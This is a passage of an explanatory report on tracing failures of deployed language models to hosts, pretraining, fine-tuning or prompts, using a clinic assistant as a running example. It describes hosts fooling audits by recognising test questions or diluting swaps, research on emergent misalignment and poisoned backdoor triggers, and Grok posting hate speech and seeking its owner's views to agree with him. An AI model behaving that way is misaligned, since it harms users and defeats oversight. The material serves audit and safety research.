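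Substitution seems to be more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They found these services' addresses in the code behind 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. Such a drop would give a clinic relying on the service reason to worry, but Zhang and colleagues note that it does not reveal which model answered.

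### Checking an answer after the event

If the clinic's supplier runs one of these audits six weeks after the complaint, it learns only which model the host is serving at that point. Karvonen and colleagues' method can check an answer the host has already given, as long as somebody has kept the exact text.

In the simplest case the temperature is zero, so the model always picks the token it scores highest. The auditor feeds the prompt and the host's answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the error is the trusted copy's highest token score minus its score for the token the host returned, so a match gives zero. Requiring every token to match would be too strict, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a thousand runs of the same prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. They therefore average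 the errors over many tokens.

In November 2025, researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens per host. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved much as they advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. An application deployer would be unlikely to notice the outdated template and prompt, and they could matter to a product whose safety depends on a few lines of instructions.

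At higher temperatures the auditor also needs the random seed, the number the host's software used to generate its random choices. With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched between unaltered copies of the model, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost every time. The reply to the clinic's patient was probably nearer 20 tokens. An auditor could check a reply that short only if the host had saved compact traces of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal the same compression within two tokens. Both methods need the weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model.

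### Hosts that recognise the test

A dishonest host can answer the auditor with the real model and everyone else with a cheaper one. Publishing the audit questions makes this easy, because a simple filter can recognise a question such as "Name a smell" and send it to the real model. Parikh acknowledges the problem but tested no defence. Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for each audit, but has not shown that the fingerprints still work after rewording. A host could also run the model correctly at temperature zero, where Karvonen and colleagues' check is easiest, and run a degraded version at the settings that paying customers use.

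Wang and colleagues tried some of these tricks themselves. They trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 sets of tools. It passed on those sets but failed on 12 new ones, which is a good reason to keep some questions secret.

A host that swapped the model for only some requests was harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution." Wang and colleagues' test no longer detected GPT-4o-mini standing in for GPT-4o once half the requests went to the genuine model. For a newer pair of models, sending 40 percent to the genuine one was enough to avoid detection. They take this as a limit on how much a cheating host can save. But a host could still swap the model for half the requests without being detected, and the patient's message would then have had an even chance of reaching the wrong model.

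### Proof from inside the host

Stronger evidence has to come from the companies that hold the files and run the machines. The most basic kind is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. A developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file.

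A valid signature therefore shows that the file is unchanged since signing, but not that the training was sound. The fine-tuner in the clinic's chain could sign a model trained without any examples of emergencies, and the signature would still be valid. Compression and further training both produce a new file that the original developer's signature doesn't cover, so the company that made the change has to sign the new file. A signed file on a host's disk also doesn't show that the host used it to answer the patient.

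By itself, a component list such as the "AI bill of materials" that the two House chairmen proposed shows only what the seller was willing to state. It is more useful when each entry includes a hash that a buyer or inspector can check against the actual files. If an entry is false, the buyer can also point to it later as a specific misstatement.

Hardware attestation goes further by checking the running machine. Some processors have a protected area and a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. When software loads into that area, the chip computes the software's hash, and the software can then hash the model's weights. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with the hashes, after signing both with its key. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. If the hashes match the expected ones, the customer knows that a genuine chip had that software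 and those weights loaded when it replied.

Attestation requires trusting the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. It also needs the host's cooperation, as Lu and colleagues note, so a customer cannot impose it on an unwilling supplier. It covers only what happens inside the protected area, so a program in front of the machine could still send some requests elsewhere unless every answer carries a signature made inside that area.

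A cryptographic proof attached to each answer can show that a particular model computed it, without anyone having to trust the hardware. Producing these proofs is too slow for practical use for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, proving a 20-token reply about chest pain would take nearly 15 hours.

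### Finding the model underneath

Even perfect proof that a host ran a certain file does not show what the file's maker built it from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses only models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. A model made by further training usually keeps answering like the original, so the test checks whether two models agree more than unrelated models do.

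Palmyra X5 is a model that the company Writer markets under its own name, without disclosing whether it started from another developer's model. Bruckner found that its fingerprint was 0.141 away from that of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B, about the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two samples from the same model. Parikh, using different questions, found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. This is good evidence that the two are closely related, but it does not prove that Writer started from Qwen's weights, since models can answer alike for other reasons, such as training on similar data.

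Heavy further training can also make a model's parent hard to detect. Nvidia documents that one of its Nemotron models came from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model has no undisclosed base.

In the clearest documented case of an outsider finding a hidden base model, a developer identified the one behind Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026 without using statistics. According to VentureBeat, the developer, known as Fynn, routed Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that displays what an application sends over the internet, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". That pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, further trained with reinforcement learning. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

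A label in a request can be wrong or out of date, so the identification became certain only when Cursor confirmed it, within hours. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. By either account, Cursor had trained the model heavily itself, so a test of whether one model was derived from another might have missed the connection.

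Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's open weights. Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the further training.

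## How can a failure be traced to pretraining, fine-tuning or prompting?

Once the clinic's supplier knows which model answered the patient, it can look for the layer at fault using a method called controlled replay. It sends the recorded input to the same model a few hundred times and counts how often the reply leaves out the ambulance. Then it changes one layer, such as the system prompt, keeps everything else the same, and counts again. A large difference between the two failure rates means the changed layer contributed.

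The supplier would learn almost nothing from a single rerun, because a language model picks its words partly at random. An assistant that fails one time in five will, on average, pass four reruns out of five. The input also has to be the whole text the model received, in its original order, including the calendar's recorded reply, since a live calendar would now offer different slots.

Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. In the clinic's case, it's enough to count a reply as a failure if it doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance. Researchers who study vaguer faults, such as hostility or deceit, usually have another language model score the answers, so the measured failure rate depends on which model they use and where they set the pass mark.

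### Who can change each layer

| Layer | How to change it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and retrieved documents | Edit the text and send it again | Application deployer, or anyone with the full text and access to the model |
| Fine-tuning as a whole | Run the released model without it | Fine-tuner, or anyone if the released model is open-weight |
| Fine-tuning data | Replace some examples and train again | Fine-tuner |
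| Developer's post-training | Run the raw pretrained model, or post-train it differently | Base model developer, or outsiders if it published the raw model |
| Pretraining | Train a new model on different text | Base model developer |

The application deployer can test its own prompt for the price of a few hundred API calls, but changing the pretraining is far more expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 6.9 billion weights, and each took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

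Outsiders usually can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developer's own post-training. A company that sells access to a model normally offers only the post-trained version, so customers can't compare it with the pretrained one. Some developers of open-weight models publish both, but the comparison is still awkward because the raw pretrained model may not treat the patient's message as a request for help. It could therefore leave out the ambulance for a different reason than the post-trained model did.

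The effects of pretraining and post-training can also be hard to separate. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used earlier, post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A habit the earlier models learned in post-training could therefore have entered Qwen2.5's pretraining.

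### An example with 200 runs per cell

Suppose the fine-tuner and the application deployer cooperate. They run the released model and the fine-tuned model 200 times each with the original system prompt, and 200 times each with a plain one. The numbers are invented.

| Replies that leave out the ambulance | Plain prompt | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2 of 200 (1%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
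| Fine-tuned model | 8 of 200 (4%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The two layers together add 21 percentage points to the failure rate. By itself the prompt adds 2 points and the fine-tuning adds 3, which explains 5 of the 21. The other 16 arise only when both are present:

22 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 16

Each company can truthfully say that its own work, used alone, did little harm. But removing the prompt would have cut the failure rate from 22 to 4 percent, so at least 18 of every 22 failures needed the prompt. Removing the fine-tuning would have cut the rate to 3 percent, so at least 19 of every 22 needed the fine-tuning. These counts add up to more than 22 because most failures needed both.

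Chance could have produced some of this pattern. The standard error of a failure rate *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.9 points for the 22 percent cell. Combining the errors of all four cells gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the interaction, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 23 points. The interval excludes zero, so there is clearly a joint effect, but its size is uncertain.

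It also depends on measuring the increases in percentage points. The prompt alone tripled the failure rate and the fine-tuning alone quadrupled it, so multiplying the two effects would give a rate of 12 percent. The baseline had only two failures in 200 runs, which is too few to rule out that the effects multiply. Percentage points seem the better measure for a clinic, since each one means that one more patient in a hundred gets a dangerous reply.

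### Dividing up a joint failure

People will still want to know how much of the failure to attribute to each company. A common method is the one the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition. An investigator would add the layers one at a time in every possible order, measure how much the failure rate rises when each layer is added, and average the rises for each layer.

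If the prompt comes first, it raises the rate from 1 to 3 percent, and the fine-tuning then raises it from 3 to 22. If the fine-tuning comes first, it raises the rate from 1 to 4, and the prompt then raises it from 4 to 22. So:

prompt's share = ½ [(3 − 1) + (22 − 4)] = 10 points

fine-tuning's share = ½ [(4 − 1) + (22 − 3)] = 11 points

The shares add up to the full 21. Each has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 95 percent margin is roughly 3.5 points either way. These runs therefore don't establish that the fine-tuner was more to blame. The gap between the shares always equals the gap between the two single-layer cells, which here had 8 and 6 failures. Reducing the margin on that gap to one point would take about 2,600 runs in each of those cells.

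Shapley's rule splits the 16 joint points equally, but nothing in the data requires that, and more runs would not settle whether it is the right way to divide the failure. One could argue that the application deployer came last, received a model that was already fine-tuned, and should have tested its prompt on it. That would assign 18 points to the prompt and 3 to the fine-tuning. Dividing the total in proportion to the separate effects gives the prompt 8.4 points and the fine-tuning 12.6. All three divisions fit the same four cells, and how a court would treat joint causes is a separate question. Unlike the failure rates and the interaction, which are findings, the shares depend on a convention that the parties could agree on before they see the results.

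### If another base model fails less often

Suppose the fine-tuner repeats its training on a different company's base model, and the result fails in 6 percent of 200 runs with the original prompt. That is 16 points lower than with the original base model, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the difference is too large to be explained by chance variation in the replies. The original base model was also part of the cause, in the sense that using the other one would have prevented most of the failures.

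That doesn't make the original base model defective. The new model may have failed in 6 percent of runs even before fine-tuning and without the prompt, in which case neither changed its failure rate. The fine-tuning may not have worked, in which case the new model would be no better at booking appointments than before. The result could also come from one lucky training run. To rule that out, the fine-tuner would have to train several times with different random seeds. Replacing the base model also replaces both its pretraining and its post-training, so the test can't separate their effects.

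The fine-tuner needs the other three cells for the new model. If they were again 1, 3 and 4 percent, the separate effects would add up to exactly 6 percent (1 + 2 + 3). All 16 joint points would then depend on the original base model as well as on the prompt and the fine-tuning. Applying Shapley's rule to three layers instead of two would split those 16 points three ways. The base model would get 5.3 points, the prompt's share would fall from 10 to 7.3, and the fine-tuning's would fall from 11 to 8.3. The shares would change only because the calculation included another layer, even though nobody had acted differently.

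### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Researchers have varied pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting in real models, and have studied fine-tuning the most. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo part of a developer's safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that harmful examples weakened the safety training most, but that ordinary, harmless ones also weakened it somewhat.

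In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, it might suggest violence.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause the effect. The insecure code also had to be something the user hadn't asked for.

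Dubiński and colleagues then changed the prompt as well, and found that one of the controls could also produce misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to plainly worded questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were framed as part of preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the framing alone did not cause the change. In GPT-4o the effect was very small, at 0.3 percent.

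Another of their experiments produced results close to the invented numbers in the clinic example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. With no system prompt, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that told it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under that prompt. Shapley's rule would assign about 11 percentage points each to the fine-tuning and the system prompt, even though neither has a noticeable effect alone.

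This is the best evidence for replaying the recorded input instead of asking a model standard test questions. That model would have passed a safety check that left out the coding prompt. In a third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave harmless replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A fine-tuner that tests its booking model only on routine appointments could miss the chest-pain problem in the same way. Testers who go beyond the recording should vary the task as well as the topic, because *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment varied more with a prompt's task than with its topic.

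A prompt can't always reproduce what training does. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave an unmodified Qwen model a conversation containing 100 harmful medical exchanges, written as though the model had given the bad advice. The model answered 194 new medical questions and gave no harmful answers. If those answers were independent, a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent could still produce that result. With 100 correct exchanges instead, the model answered 240 questions. It answered fewer after the harmful examples because they made it deliberate until it ran out of space. An investigator who counted only harmful answers would have missed this effect.

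#### How well the result has held up

Later work has reproduced emergent misalignment many times but made it look more fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model in turn on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model from later bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A fine-tuner that replaces suspect examples could be misled in the same way unless the replacements match the originals in length and style.

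The base model matters a great deal too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test items from the subject area of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ after it, their measure of the change is

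Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent has worsened by 40 of a possible 80 points, so its Δ is 0.5. Average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers, and these controls barely changed the models.

This looks like the clinic's 22 and 6 percent on a larger scale, and the same doubts apply. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which may be why so little changed. Ministral-3-14B became less capable as well as less well behaved, so its lower capability could explain some of its score. Domingues and colleagues trained each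 combination only once.

All of this can happen without bad training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports unsafe and discriminatory answers after fine-tuning on examples that were harmless in their original context. The receptionists' messages in the clinic's chain were probably examples like these. Each was a proper reply to the patient who received it, and a filter that checked them one by one would have passed them all.

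### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case in which reading the training data would not help trace a model's behaviour to its source. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often named the teacher's animal as its favourite, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. This matters for supply chains because companies often train their models on text that other models wrote.

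Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment while varying the training method and the system prompt. LoRA replaces a block of the model's weights *W*₀ with

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where training changes only the two narrow matrices *B* and *A*. The rank *r* sets how much they can express, and *α* sets how strongly they count. The effect peaked at a middling rank that differed from animal to animal, and it vanished when the researchers trained all of the weights instead.

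The effect depended just as much on the prompt. One Qwen student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with an ordinary rate of 8.9 percent. The rate was 12.9 percent with no system prompt and 19.9 percent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Most of that 19.9 percent probably came from the prompt's wording rather than any match with the training prompt, because a student trained without a system prompt mentioned wolves in 18.8 percent of its answers under the same ChatGPT prompt.

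Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning passes on traits unreliably. This makes a failure harder to attribute when someone else chose the training settings. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. A customer whose model picked up an odd habit there could replace the data and retrain, but couldn't find out whether the original data would have been harmless with a different rank.

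### Faults that start in the base model

To test the effect of pretraining directly, researchers have to pretrain several models differently and treat them identically afterwards. Tice and colleagues did this with four versions of one small model. They varied only how much the pretraining text said about AI systems and whether those systems behaved well. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action.

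Before post-training, the version trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time on the main set of questions. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the training data, lowered this to 9 percent. Adding documents about badly behaved systems instead raised it to 51 percent. All the versions then went through the same post-training, but the difference from pretraining remained. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary version still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained with documents about well-behaved AI.

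The harmful documents made the raw model behave worse, but after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. An investigator who found these documents in the pretraining data and knew their effect on the raw model would have been wrong to blame them for the finished model's failures. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

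Faults planted on purpose can also fade. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes models whose answers changed in response to a hidden trigger. About 100 corrective examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and further training brought it close to zero in Pythia, a small open model.

#### Swapping instead of removing

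Few people can afford to pretrain a model for an investigation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a cheaper design that relies on existing models. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each one separately on the two datasets that had been used to teach these models to follow instructions, with three random seeds for every combination.

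The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a question with and without the biasing detail, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the 32 scores form a profile of the model. The profiles grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. The random seed made a small difference.

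Comparing the models only with and without instruction training would have suggested that the training caused the biases. One of these biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both raw models scored close to zero on one measure of it. After their original instruction training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction. But the swap shows that the raw model largely determined the direction in which training shifted the bias. A developer therefore can't rule out its model as a contributing cause by saying that a fault was absent before fine-tuning.

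The developer's post-training seems to be the main source of some faults. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested how often models change an answer to follow a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion. Before post-training, four of the five models did this at only 0.2% to 4% of the rate they did afterward. But the models already had faint internal traces of the tendency, which post-training made three to five times stronger.

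All these comparisons require the raw model, as does *TuCo* (2025), which estimates how much fine-tuning contributed to a single response. A clinic's supplier with access only to a finished commercial model can't run any of them, but the developer could run them for the supplier.

### The prompts nobody sees in full

The application deployer's prompt is the easiest layer to change, but it may not be the only prompt in use. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack of instructions to which the model's developer and downstream companies each contribute, and each sees only its own. A deployer that replays a failure with its system prompt emptied may still be testing the model with someone else's hidden instructions.

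Neumann and colleagues tested whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 50 labels for people, such as "Christian" or "union leader". In one version, the system prompt gave the user's label. In another, the user said "I am" followed by the label. A control version did not say who the user was. The models then described each of the 50 groups to each kind of user, and a program scored how negative the descriptions were.

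For each group *j*, the researchers took the gap between the most negative and least negative score *s* that it received across all audiences *i*:

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

They averaged this over the groups and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. Among the six models, the difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335) and effectively zero for GPT-4o mini (−0.003). In a further test with 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should get an organ transplant first, moving the fact also changed how models ranked the cases.

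The result is weaker evidence for the effect of position than the title suggests, because the two versions also differed in wording. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", but the version with the user's statement had no such line. That instruction could easily explain why Claude described centrists scornfully when it was told it was speaking to a socialist. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have had to use the same sentence in both places. The experiment does show that a few words from a deployer, invisible to the user, can change how a model describes people.

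### When xAI blamed Grok's prompt

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting hateful messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had trained the model, hosted it and built the product, so it could replay the failure with any layer changed. xAI said in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in part on his blog, that it had done something similar through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test that removes one part to see what changes.

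xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hate speech already in the thread. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had brought back the outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. In a passage that Wccftech quotes, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

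The explanation is plausible, especially since the trouble came with the update. But replays that remove three lines can only show that the failure depended on those lines. They can't show that the model played no part, just as the clinic's prompt test couldn't rule out the fine-tuner's work as a cause. The phrase is fair if xAI meant only that the update didn't change the model's weights. To claim that any model would have behaved this way, xAI needed to try the lines on other models and report the results.

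Dubiński and colleagues tested almost exactly that. One of their system prompts combined the line about political correctness with the one about tone. It did not produce misaligned answers from unmodified GPT-4.1 or from GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on secure code. It did produce them at a high rate from versions fine-tuned on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This makes it hard to believe that the choice of model was irrelevant, though it doesn't refute xAI's explanation, because the test questions were not threads full of hateful posts and the prompt lacked the third line.

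Outsiders could have checked part of xAI's account. The posts that Grok answered and the three lines were public, so anyone with developer access to the same Grok model could have run the posts with and without the lines and compared the failure rates. They would not have had the rest of the instructions or the exact form in which X passed a thread to the model, so failing to reproduce the behaviour would have been only weak evidence against xAI's account. The quoted parts of the statement also give no failure rates or numbers of runs to check their results against. Without Grok's raw pretrained model, nobody outside xAI could test whether the lines would have had the same effect after different post-training.

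xAI changed the prompt again a week later, for a different problem. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said on the subject. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred it should agree with the company or with Musk, and rewrote the system prompt. This time xAI's own explanation was about how the model reasoned, while the repair was in the prompt. An outsider who had saved Grok's answers could ask the same questions again and see whether the searches had stopped. If they had, the new prompt could prevent the behaviour, but the old prompt need not have caused it.

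## Can a model's weights or training data show where a behaviour came from?

Controlled replay might show the clinic's supplier that the fine-tuning helped cause the missing warning, but not which of the receptionists' messages were responsible. Researchers look for that finer detail in the training data, the changes fine-tuning makes inside the model, and the words of the input.

Most of these methods produce a match or a score, which is only evidence of association. Evidence of cause requires an intervention, either removing the suspect training examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour has gone, or changing the suspect words in the input and running the model again.

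The table shows who could use each method on a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer and the hosts it has chosen.

| Method | What it needs | Who could run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the reply's wording | The reply and the full training data | Base model developer |
| Estimate each training example's influence | Weights and training data | Base model developer, including for a customer's fine-tuning data if it still has them |
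| Compare the model before and after fine-tuning | Both sets of weights | Base model developer |
| Score the words of the input | Weights and the exact input | Base model developer, or a host with the weights, if it has the text |

A fine-tuner that started from an open-weight model could run the last two methods itself and estimate the influence of its own data. A fine-tuner of a closed model can still search its own data for matching text. Any customer can try a crude version of the last method by deleting words from the prompt and calling the model again.

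### Searching the training data for the same words

The quickest way to connect a reply with training data is to search the data for the reply's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. The data for the largest model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

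The tool first finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the data, ignoring any that sit inside a longer match. It then keeps the most unusual stretches, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges the overlaps, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of 458 tokens, because the tool searches an index in which every passage in the data is already sorted alphabetically.

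It keeps a number of stretches equal to 5 percent of the reply's length in tokens, so a 20-token reply about an appointment would yield just one. Rewording can also make the source harder to find. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short, common ones, and the true source no longer ranked first.

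Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the reply. The model may have learned the phrase from many other documents, or put it together from parts. A missing warning is even harder to trace. A search could find sources for "Thursday at ten", but it has no text to match for a sentence about an ambulance that the assistant never wrote.

### Estimating the influence of each example

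Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, don't depend on matching words. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let *φ* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a reply without the warning, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on training example *z*. Then

influence of *z* on *φ* = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

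The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on *z* fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. *H*, the Hessian, describes how quickly error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move from their trained values, and its inverse makes the movement larger in directions where that error rises slowly. ∇*φ* converts this movement into a change in behaviour. If the result is positive, counting that example more heavily in training would make the failure more likely.

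Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. With 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries. A common method called EK-FAC approximates *H* in compressed form, one layer at a time. Methods that need less computation leave *H* out and check whether the example and the behaviour would shift the weights in similar directions. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, researchers often consider only the small added matrices.

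*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an approximate influence function took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 fine-tuning examples. At that rate, the fine-tuner in the clinic's chain could score 6,000 messages in about two hours. Scoring OLMo's 3.2 billion documents on the same hardware would take more than a century, and Liu and colleagues call the method intractable at that scale.

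Influence scores based on a single reply also tend to favour training examples that only resemble the reply on the surface, which makes them a poor guide to the source of a general habit. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the reply with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates that direction took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. In tests on four fine-tuning datasets, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and the full method worked best.

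Another limitation of the standard formula is that it describes the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, whereas an investigator wants to know what would have happened without the example. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects in a small image classifier, where they could calculate both accurately. The two produced different rankings, so even a perfect calculation of the formula can mislead an investigator about the effect of removing an example.

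### Does removing the data remove the behaviour?

Training data can show where a behaviour came from when a limited set of examples planted it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and poisoned some of the examples, so that a trigger in a certain context produced a wrong answer. The trigger worked 80.9 percent of the time. When they removed the 10 percent of the training data ranked most influential and trained again, the trigger worked only about 5 percent of the time, and performance on clean questions changed little.

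That ranking was based on the model's score for the answer itself, and about 84 percent of the examples in its top tenth were poisoned. When the researchers used the average error over the whole response instead, only half of the top tenth were. The method, model and data were the same, so the difference came from the choice of what to measure. *DATE-LM* (2025) also tested planted errors and found that removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made models repeat fewer false facts.

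Behaviour that comes from the whole dataset is much harder to remove. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they removed the most influential fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times, varying the starting point and the order of the data, the rate fell only to 40 percent.

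The scores carried information, since removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. But a random 5 percent of the examples was enough to make the model about as misaligned as the full dataset did, so whatever the researchers removed, enough examples remained to produce the same behaviour.

The clinic's case looks more like the career advice than the planted trigger. If thousands of messages all end in a booking, a small group of them is unlikely to have caused the missing warning. Adding examples of emergencies would probably help the fine-tuner more than searching for the worst of its existing messages.

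Repetition also makes the search less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact came from one document, an influence method called TRAK found that document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 percent of them. A simple keyword search did well throughout, partly because the facts contained distinctive names.

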